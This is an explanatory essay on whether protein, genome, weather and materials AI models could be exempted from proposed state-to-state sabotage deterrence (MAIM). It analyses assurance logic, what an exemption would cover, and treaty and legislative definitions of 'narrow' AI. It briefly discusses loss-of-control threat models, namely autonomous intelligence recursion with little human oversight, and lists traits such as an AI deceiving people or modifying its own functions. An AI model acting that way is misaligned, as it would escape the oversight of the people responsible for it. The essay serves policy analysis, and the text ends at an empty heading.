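# Exempting specialised scientific AI from deterrent threats between states

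## What would it mean to exempt an AI system from a deterrent threat?

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by threatening to punish the action or make it fail. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that states will deter each other over advanced AI much as they do with nuclear weapons, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival overwhelming power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

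Much AI, such as the systems that predict protein shapes or the weather, has no obvious connection with that kind of power. An exemption would be a declared promise not to threaten or attack a specified class of AI work as long as it meets specified conditions. Both the threat and the exemption are proposals, and no state has adopted such a regime.

### The threat

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, set out MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument that September in reply to critics. The argument is that a state with sole access to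 superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not stake their survival on a promise that it would behave well, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI.

A rival with these fears has options ranging from espionage, through covert sabotage and cyberattack, to physical attack on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attacks to work for now, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax. Critics have challenged much of this reasoning. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes the assumption that states can observe one another's progress, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*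 (2026) cites several other critics.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that matters for any exemption. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state strikes first, disabling a project whenever it perceives an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The target is any project the rival believes to be destabilising, meaning it could give its owner overwhelming power or escape control. A protein laboratory with no interest in superintelligence is therefore safe only if foreign analysts believe it has none.

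The main trigger in the proposal is "intelligence recursion", which means fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. A huge fleet of AI systems would design the next generation of AI with little human oversight, and each generation would speed up the one after. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible way for a country to turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and also a plausible way to lose control of the resulting AI.

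### What the proposal says about acceptable use

A trigger of this kind implies that most AI is not a target, but this does not amount to a promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address the matter in a short passage on separating destabilising projects from acceptable use. They say states should avoid hitting consumer-facing AI services by mistake, and they call for transparency so that a rival can tell what a data centre is doing before deciding to disable it. The passage does not define a class of exempt scientific systems.

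Exempting scientific AI, such as weather models, would probably require a different test from the one used for consumer chatbots. The consumer example sorts AI by what its owner is doing with it. The model behind a popular chatbot may be the most capable one its owner sells, and the same model could also be used for AI research. A scientific exemption would more naturally sort AI by what the system can do, which calls for different evidence.

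An exemption also needs clearer limits than a threat does, which may put it at odds with Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguous red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Law also relies on imprecise words like "reasonable". This is a fair defence of a vague threat, since a rival unsure where the line is will stay well back from it. But the same doubt undermines an exemption. A ministry deciding whether to fund a large genome model needs to know that the model is exempt. Otherwise, the uncertainty that discourages recursion will discourage the genome model too, or lead the ministry to hide it. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work, and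 they expect continuing talks between states to clarify the red lines. Those talks could also produce an exemption.

As of December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed or rejected MAIM. The nearest American discussion is in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field that proposes a national AI deterrence strategy and treats the lack of one as a significant gap. That strategy would deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI through economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It conflicts with MAIM, because a government that followed the advice would be promising to punish the sabotage by which MAIM is supposed to work.

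### Which systems are "narrow"?

The candidates for an exemption are narrow systems, which are AI systems built to do one kind of task in one field, such as predicting protein structures or weather. A general-purpose model, usually trained on text and code, can do many unrelated tasks, including drafting a contract, repairing a program and suggesting an experiment. Worries about recursion centre on general-purpose models because AI research requires programming, reading, planning and running experiments, and a weather model does none of these.

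Foundation models fall on both sides of this division. The term covers any large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, and the data can be broad within a single field. Developers might adapt a model trained on protein sequences from many organisms to predict structures, judge the effect of a mutation or propose an enzyme, even though the model never processes English text. A treaty that exempted everything except foundation models would therefore leave out some of the scientific systems it was meant to protect.

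Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations in ten days, and a hundred such chips would take a hundred days to reach the same total. Negotiators like the measure because it is a single number that can be determined without inspecting the model, but it does not show what the model has learned.

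### Why a threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard explanation of why a state that threatens sabotage should also promise restraint. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argued that a threat is meant to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes "if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling added that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has a stronger incentive to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

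A little algebra makes the point exact. Suppose a state is deciding whether to begin an intelligence recursion. Let *p* be the chance that its rival sabotages it if it does, and *q* the chance that the rival sabotages it even if it holds back. Sabotage costs the state *L*, and an undisturbed recursion would bring it *G*. Crossing the line is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth −*qL*. The state does better to hold back when

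(*p* − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* and *G* are both 100. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the left side is 50 and the right side is 40, so the threat works. If *q* rises to 0.4 because the rival has become less careful about whom it hits, the left side drops to 20 and the threat fails, even though the rival is just as likely as before to punish a recursion.

An exemption is a way to lower *q*, but it can also lower *p* if states can hide forbidden work behind it. Suppose a badly policed exemption lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.05 but lets through enough cover projects (forbidden work declared as exempt science) that *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The left side is then 45 and the right side 50, so the state goes ahead. A fall in *p* weakens deterrence more than an equal fall in *q* strengthens it, because a lower *p* also makes an undisturbed recursion more likely. When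 *L* and *G* are equal, as here, the exemption strengthens deterrence only if *q* falls more than twice as far as *p*.

A threatening state has a further reason to offer an exemption. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues that a state loses about as much by halting an AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since either way the programme is gone. This is much less true if the state that halts can keep its protein, weather and materials work undisturbed, along with the computers needed for it.

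Schelling thought that deterrent threats usually include an implicit assurance that a side that holds back won't be attacked. Each day that it holds back and nobody shoots confirms this. That works best for a line nobody has yet crossed. Making a rival stop something it is already doing is closer to what Schelling called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, and it raises questions about how much must stop and by when. These are easy to answer for a discrete activity like an overflight, but even "stop altogether" is ambiguous when the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI development looks much more like this second kind of activity, and it is already under way, so an unspoken assurance is unlikely to be enough.

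The rival also has reason to want the promise stated precisely. Schelling described "salami tactics", in which a challenger advances by steps each too small to provoke a response. The owner of an exempt protein model might add scientific papers to its training data, then computer code, then the ability to plan and run experiments. It would be hard to say at which step it stopped being a protein model.

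Most of the historical evidence on assurance comes from efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) found that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, and attributed many of the failures to targets expecting punishment even if they complied. Steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Tying several demands to a single punishment can also undermine assurance. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed that sanctions would continue anyway over apartheid. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

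Pauly concludes from these cases, in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's final chapter, that a coercer should attach each demand to a punishment it can lift separately. This is hard to do with sabotage when a data centre hosts several kinds of work. Disclosure is another difficulty. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq tried to concede only what it thought its opponents already knew, because it feared that new admissions would invite more punishment. A state asked to register its scientific computers for an exemption might have the same fear, since it would be telling its rival where they are. The cases are few and mostly involve compellence. They make the logic of assurance believable but do not show how much difference assurance would make in a contest over AI.

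A related written assurance exists in draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would explicitly allow "Protective Actions" against states developing superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. The drafters argue that being explicit lets them describe when such actions are acceptable, and they insist that force should stop once the threat is clearly gone. That assurance concerns how an attack would end, whereas an exemption would specify which work should never be attacked. In a treaty like this one, a clause permitting science that the general rule would otherwise forbid is called a carve-out. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, so an exemption from it could simply be a declaration by one government to another.

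### Exempting a model, a training run, a facility or a programme

Saying that a protein model is exempt does not specify what the rival has agreed not to target. Suppose a university institute trains a protein model for three weeks on chips rented in a commercial data centre. Another customer is training a general-purpose model in the same building, and a rival state considers this second project destabilising.

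If the promise covers the model, the rival may not corrupt or delete the file containing the numbers that training produces and the software that runs them. The rival gives up almost nothing by agreeing to this, and the institute gains little, because the file is not finished until training ends, and after that the institute can keep copies elsewhere. The promise must also specify whether the model stays exempt after somebody trains it further on new data.

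A promise about the training run protects the three weeks of computing. That is more useful, because covert sabotage under MAIM would aim to degrade training runs. But if the rival cuts power to the building to stop the other customer, the protein run stops too. That would break a promise not to harm the run, but arguably not one that only ruled out targeting it.

Exempting the facility removes that doubt by putting the building, its power and its cooling off limits. But it also protects the general-purpose model housed there. Any state with a destabilising project would want to move it into the same building as the exempt biology work, so a rival would be foolish to agree unless the building held only exempt work. That condition is hard to meet in commercial data centres, which rent to whoever pays.

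A research programme consists of the institute's staff, funding, equipment, plans and future models. Scientists would probably prefer an exemption for the whole programme, since it would protect future work as well as current work. It would also require the largest commitment from the rival state, which would be promising not to threaten systems that nobody has designed yet, at an institute that may well use a general-purpose model to write its code.

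Four acts of sabotage show how far the answers diverge.

| The promise attaches to | Corrupting the finished model | Spoiling the training run | Cutting the building's power to stop the other customer | Sabotaging next year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The training run | Allowed once the run is over | Forbidden | Open to dispute | Allowed |
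| The facility | Forbidden only inside the building | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only inside the building |
| The research programme | Forbidden | Forbidden | Open to dispute | Forbidden |

Espionage is deliberately left out of the table. A rival that stopped spying on exempt work would lose one of its few ways to check that the work still qualified for exemption, and would probably want inspections in exchange. Inspections would be easiest if the training run took place in a building used for nothing else. The institute in the example is renting for three weeks and has a neighbour it did not choose, so it could not offer inspectors such a building.

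## Which scientific AI systems are the candidates, and how do they work?

The obvious candidates for an exemption are models for proteins, genomes, weather and materials. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the network an example, measures how far its prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, but scientific models differ from them in their training data and in the kind of answer they can give.

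### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, could predict many protein shapes almost as accurately as laboratory methods. AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It also predicts the shapes of complexes, in which a protein binds to other molecules such as a drug, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026).

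A chemist enters the protein's amino-acid sequence and the drug's chemical structure into a model of this kind. Most of the newer models work by diffusion. In training, software scrambles the atoms of a known structure with random noise, and the network learns to undo the scrambling. In use, the network starts from random positions and adjusts them step by step until it reaches a plausible structure. The output is the atoms' coordinates and a confidence score. A common test counts a prediction as correct if the drug's atoms lie, on average, within 0.2 nanometres of their true positions.

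The chemist then has to decide whether to believe the answer. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes this as a central challenge for anyone using these models on new problems, and proposes a check. Because each run has a random start, a chemist can run the model many times and see whether the answers agree. Across seven models, agreement was a sign of accuracy.

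Even a correct structure does not show how strongly the drug binds, and AlphaFold 3 does not predict this directly. The open model Boltz-2 predicts binding strength because its developers also trained it on 1.2 million measured binding values. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-design sister company, reported that its private system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting drug–protein structures.

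Protein design runs the process in reverse. The scientist starts with a job, such as blocking a protein that helps tumours grow, and looks for a sequence that will do it. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC, the latest in a family of models that includes ESM3 from 2024. ESMC learned to predict the amino acids in about 2.8 billion natural sequences. Evolution tends to discard proteins that don't work, so the patterns in the surviving sequences carry information about how proteins fold and bind. Another network, ESMFold2, uses ESMC's representation of a sequence to predict its three-dimensional structure, and designers can search for new sequences whose predicted structures fit the target.

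Biohub's researchers tried this on five proteins involved in cancer and immunity, then tested the designs in the laboratory. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound to their targets, as did 15–29% of the designs in formats derived from antibodies. The computer search took days. Biohub contrasts this with the three to four years it usually takes to develop one candidate for preclinical work, though the search is only part of that process.

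Results like these are persuasive because researchers made the molecules and measured them. Computational benchmarks, in which software judges whether a design should work, are weaker evidence. In October 2026 the University of Washington and the chip company NVIDIA released RFD4-Proteina, an open design model. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that it succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computational benchmarks. It also did well in laboratory tests. In a few days, one doctoral student designed a pesticide-degrading enzyme that far outperformed a previous best that had taken months.

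People still choose the target, decide which designs to make, make them and test them. Laboratories often use structure prediction to rank candidates and test the promising ones first. *FoldKit* (2026) credits this practice with raising the success rate of experiments. Clinical trials come much later. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, it was still moving its first drug programmes towards trials.

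### Genomes

A genome model treats DNA as text written in four letters, A, C, G and T. The best known is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released in February 2025 with NVIDIA and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* how they trained the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Its task was to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA. The stretches grew from about 8,000 letters to a million during training, so the model could learn relationships between distant parts of a genome.

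After training, the network can assign a probability *P* to any sequence, which provides a way to judge mutations. The user calculates

score = log *P*(mutated sequence) − log *P*(normal sequence).

A strongly negative score means that the mutated sequence looks unlike those that have survived evolution, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Evo 2's training data had no gene labels, but its scores still drop sharply for mutations in the three-letter signals that mark where a protein-coding gene begins.

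How well this works depends a great deal on the test. Researchers often report the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the smaller version of Evo 2 on mutations in ACVRL1, a gene linked to a hereditary disorder of the blood vessels. The model scored 0.797 on 309 mutations. On the 39 mutations used to compare it with other tools, it scored 0.708, while AlphaMissense, a model built specifically to judge protein mutations, scored 0.935. Those last two scores are imprecise because only 11 of the 39 mutations were in the harmless group.

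Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, got a much better result in a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. Its method scored 0.997 on 839,000 mutations from the public database ClinVar. Much of the difference probably comes from an additional classifier, which Goodfire trained on Evo 2's internal representations instead of relying on the raw score. The mix of mutations also affects the score. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a retrospective from March 2026, describes a test on farm animals in which the model scored 0.921 with all types of mutation pooled, but 0.844 when the testers matched the types. Some types are usually harmful, so a model can get a high pooled score largely by recognising those types.

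Evo 2 can also write DNA by predicting one letter at a time. Arc's researchers trained it further on thousands of related genomes and used it to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 multiplied and attacked the intended bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. For safety, the developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data.

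Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, predicts what a piece of DNA does in a particular type of cell. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained it on laboratory measurements from human and mouse cells, and describe it in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The user enters a million letters of DNA, the species and a cell type, and the model predicts how active the genes are, which stretches of DNA are accessible to the cell's machinery, and several other measurements. To predict the effect of a mutation, the user runs the model on the normal and mutated sequences and compares the results.

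One test used mutations believed to change how active a gene is in particular cells. At a threshold where 90% of flagged mutations were truly responsible for such a change, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many responsible mutations as the earlier methods did. The team has also scored nearly 7 million human genetic variants. Each score is a hypothesis, so an experiment, and eventually a doctor, must still establish whether a mutation explains someone's illness.

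### Weather

Traditional forecasting software solves the equations of physics for a grid covering the atmosphere. A machine-learned model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. GraphCast and GenCast, from Google DeepMind, and Aurora, from Microsoft, helped establish this approach. Forecasting centres now run their own models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 nations, introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in February 2025. When ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, it stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and Aurora.

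A forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, including temperature, wind and pressure at many heights. The network predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point, repeating the process until the end of the forecast. Early models of this kind produced forecasts that were too smooth and lacked small-scale features, as Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. Smoothing helps a network minimise its average error, because a sharp storm predicted in the wrong place adds more error than a vague one.

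ECMWF's solution was an ensemble, a group of slightly different forecasts. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how developers inject random noise into the network during training and score a small group of its forecasts together. The network learns to turn the noise into a realistic spread of outcomes. In daily use the system produces 51 forecasts, and if 40 of them contain a storm, the forecaster can put the chance of a storm at a little under 80%.

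Gains in weather forecasting are easier to measure than gains in biology because forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows. ECMWF (2025) found that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20%. As a rough comparison, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that improvements to the physics-based ensemble reduced errors in surface temperature and wind by 10%. ECMWF also says the AI ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

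The newest model, AIFS-SUBS, forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It moves forward a day at a time, which leaves fewer steps in which errors can build up (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). ECMWF trained it on weather records from 1979 to 2024 but held back 2007 to 2011 for testing. The test needed several years because much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year, such as a sudden warming of the upper atmosphere over the pole. From the second week to the sixth, the model matched the physics-based system. Its forecasts of part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that affects weather around the world, also stayed useful about eight days longer.

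These models do not yet replace the older software. AIFS still needs a physics-based system to combine readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft into its starting estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a trial of a model that works directly from the readings. People also maintain the instruments, check the forecasts and decide whether to issue a warning.

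### Materials

Researchers use materials models to look for crystals (solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern) with properties useful for batteries, electronics or carbon capture. Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, predicted the energy of candidate crystals to find stable ones. It proposed about 2.2 million new structures and rated roughly 380,000 as the most stable. Chemists soon questioned how many were new or useful.

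Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures to match a property the user specifies, such as resistance to compression, instead of screening a long list of candidates. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a diffusion model, like the newer protein models. The network starts from a random structure and refines the types of atom, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit together. According to Microsoft's product page, *MatterGen*, it was trained on roughly 608,000 stable materials. Scientists then have to check the proposed structure's stability with more exact calculations, work out how to make the material and measure the result.

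For a laboratory demonstration, the team asked MatterGen for a material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals, bulk modulus being the standard measure of resistance to compression. MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Researchers made it and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. Microsoft describes the material as novel.

That claim has not held up well. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* argues that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data. The confusion comes from disordered crystals, in which different elements share the same positions more or less at random. MatterGen proposed an ordered arrangement of tantalum and chromium, but the laboratory sample was disordered. The sample's X-ray pattern was a good match for a disordered compound of the same elements reported in 1972. The critics say that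 software often mistakes known disordered materials for new ordered ones, so the problem probably extends beyond this compound.

The measurement of 169 gigapascals is still valid, and it is some evidence that MatterGen can find a material that fits a description, but not that it discovers new ones. Zeni and colleagues also report that MatterGen's structures are more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generative models, but that comparison relies on computer checks, including the newness check that failed here. Of the four families, materials models currently have the weakest record of confirmed benefits, so a government defending an exemption for them would have to rely more on the argument that they are harmless.

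### Why these systems cannot do AI research

The argument that a model is harmless starts with its inputs and outputs. AIFS takes in numbers describing the atmosphere and returns numbers of the same kind, so a user cannot request or receive a computer program from it. More weather data or a larger network might improve its forecasts, but neither would give it knowledge of programming.

Evo 2 is a harder case because it learned by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as language models learn to predict the next fragment of text. Language models can work out a rule from a few examples in their input, even if they were never trained on that rule. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 could do the same. They made 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or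 flipping every digit. They wrote the strings in DNA letters, showed Evo 2 some solved examples and asked it to solve a new one.

After 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 solved over 40% of the puzzles. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a comparable amount of computing, solved about 35% of the same puzzles written with unfamiliar digits. All three did better than guessing the most common answer. Breslow and colleagues caution that the format may have favoured Evo 2 and that their result proves only that the ability exists.

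A genome model can therefore do more than process DNA, but this ability is still very far from AI research. There are only 256 possible strings of eight binary digits, and the model often failed even after seeing half of them with their answers. The largest version did no better than one about a sixth of its size. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Evo 2 could read a paper or write a training program. However, a list of its training data would not have revealed the ability it did show, which suggests that an exemption should depend on testing what a model can do.

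Some features of scientific models could look suspicious to an outsider. AlphaGenome 2 learned partly by imitating eight earlier versions of itself, and developers of protein models also use predicted structures as training data. A poorly drafted rule against AI that trains AI would forbid both. Neither is intelligence recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because people designed the procedure and the result is a better model of cells or proteins that is no better at designing AI. Publicity can also mislead, and an intelligence analyst who had only the press releases might reasonably worry. Biohub calls its release a "world model", and UW Medicine credits RFD4-Proteina with "biomolecular reasoning" and compares it to language models with adjustable thinking effort.

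The argument is weaker for the larger systems and teams around a model. Isomorphic Labs combines its drug-design models with agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and those agents may be able to do much more than predict how a molecule binds. The people who build scientific models can also move to other work. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, is among the contributors to Evo 2. Training a 40-billion-parameter genome model gives a team practice running large computing jobs, and much of that experience would carry over to training a language model.

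### How much civilian value is at stake?

Protein models have the widest reach. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used its free database of AlphaFold predictions, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. The database holds over 200 million structures, and FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on* reports that more than 35,000 publications cite AlphaFold. Biohub's atlas, released in 2026, contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. These figures show that scientists find the predictions useful, but they do not measure how many patients have benefited, which is much harder to establish.

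Many of the people who benefit from these systems live in countries that might one day make such threats. Biohub, the Arc Institute and ECMWF all release models that anyone can download for free, and users had downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times by March 2026. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026), a forecasting contest endorsed by the World Meteorological Organization, features leading teams from China, Europe and the United States. A state that sabotaged such a project would deprive its own scientists of the next version.

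A finished protein or genome model hardly needs protection because so many copies are in circulation. A weather service is more exposed because forecasts soon lose their value. ECMWF runs its AI models four times a day with fresh observations, so forecasters could miss a new AI forecast within six hours of an attack on its computers.

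## How could "narrow" be defined so that two rivals would apply it alike?

To protect a weather service, an exemption has to distinguish it from the projects a rival fears, and officials in two hostile governments would have to draw that line in the same place. Existing proposals classify AI by its purpose, properties, range of tasks or possible effects. They address the same problem of how to stop superintelligence without also stopping medical research, though nobody wrote them with MAIM in mind.

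### Purpose

The fullest treaty text is Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The article restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. This appears to cover nearly all the candidates for an exemption.

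But the permission covers only application research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", so a scientific purpose is not enough, and somebody has to predict what the research will lead to. The article states this condition in two ways. One paragraph restricts application research only if it advances general capabilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence), but the next omits those words. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model to plan drug experiments, and the model becomes slightly better at planning in general. A rival could object under the second wording to research that the laboratory defends under the first.

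The effects of research are hard to predict, even for people acting in good faith. MIRI's drafters mention the transformer, the network design behind most language models, as an innovation that showed how quickly AI can advance. But the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so an official reading their plans at the time could reasonably have classed the work as an improvement to one application.

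The restricted list includes better methods for training general-purpose models and methods that would greatly reduce the computing needed to develop them. A team of protein modellers might do restricted work by accident if they found a way to train their network with much less computing and the method also suited language models. To allow for this, the draft requires each state to set up secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries.

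Some of the restrictions could reach further into science. The drafters leave open restricting connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-scale training runs used only approved methods, and would treat a new method as a sign of restricted research. This would also flag ordinary scientific progress. For example, ECMWF improved its forecasts by injecting random noise into its network during training, and a large project that tried something similar for the first time would have to explain it to inspectors.

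An office with delegates from each member state would settle hard cases and could also revise the definition. American and Chinese auditors might work inside projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The article therefore serves more as a starting point for a committee than as a definition. That may be reasonable in a treaty with inspectors and a standing organisation, but MAIM in its simplest form has neither, so each government would have to interpret the words for itself.

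### Properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, classifies AI systems by their properties instead of their purpose. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep The Future Human*, uses three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all three at a high level. The least worrying systems have only one. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and a small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is extremely capable but plays only one game. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre thinks managing them will take major efforts.

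Most of the scientific models resemble AlphaGo. They exceed human ability at a particular prediction task and do nothing until somebody runs them. The scheme explains why a very powerful protein model might be less alarming than a mediocre system that can do many things autonomously.

Two rivals could still disagree about each property, because all three come in degrees. A weather model that moves forward six hours at a time takes 40 steps to produce a ten-day forecast, with nobody intervening. Hardly anyone would call that autonomy, since the model only repeats a calculation without choosing what to do. A system that selects its own laboratory experiments is harder to classify. Aguirre wants autonomous systems to have the kind of guarantees engineers use, with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Rivals could compare these probabilities, but they are rarely available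 for today's neural networks.

The scheme also depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre favours combining several limited components into a larger system that is general and capable but stays under strict human control. A foreign analyst might find nothing to object to in a protein model, a planning program and a laboratory robot when examining each separately, but conclude that together they had every forbidden property.

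### Range of tasks

The European Union already has to distinguish general-purpose AI models from narrower ones, because its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The Act defines these as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

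The guidelines also describe models that pass the computing threshold but still do not count, because they do only a narrow set of tasks. Examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess or video games, and modelling the weather. The transcription model is the most useful example for a negotiator. It produces text, but only the words somebody has spoken, so a test based on the type of output would wrongly count it.

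Defining "narrow" by the number of tasks a model can do is the most practical of the definitions, since two governments can run the same model and see what it does. But they might count the tasks differently. A genome model can score mutations, find genes and design viruses that attack bacteria, which could count as three tasks or as the single task of modelling DNA. The European Commission's rule of thumb avoids that dispute for genome models, because they do not generate language. However, the rule is meant for a law about products, and European regulators want to know whether a model could end up inside many different applications. A rival under MAIM wants to know whether it could help with AI research, which even a system with only one task could do.

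### Outcome

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it is capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Developers would also have to stop work on the largest models until a new federal department had set rules. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In Britain, a private member's bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI also aims to prevent superintelligence, but such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons'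 *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The ban on superintelligence would spare specialised systems by implication, since a weather model beats people at only one thing. But "most" means little without an agreed list of domains. If 60 of the 100 tasks on a list came from molecular biology, a very good biological model could exceed people at most of them even if it couldn't read. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary that preceded the bill, set a lower threshold, covering systems that match people across a broad range of tasks and any system that somebody could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' wording changed considerably before the bill reached Congress.

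Another part of the bill comes closer to covering scientific models. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions and providing "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Yet the weapons trait alone could bring a biological design model with no general abilities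 under the ban.

Two honest readers could disagree about what "greatly" means. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason calls it debatable whether a doubling is "great". Presumably, a government that wanted to call a foreign project forbidden would argue that it is, and the project's owner would disagree.

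### Tests that an inspector could run

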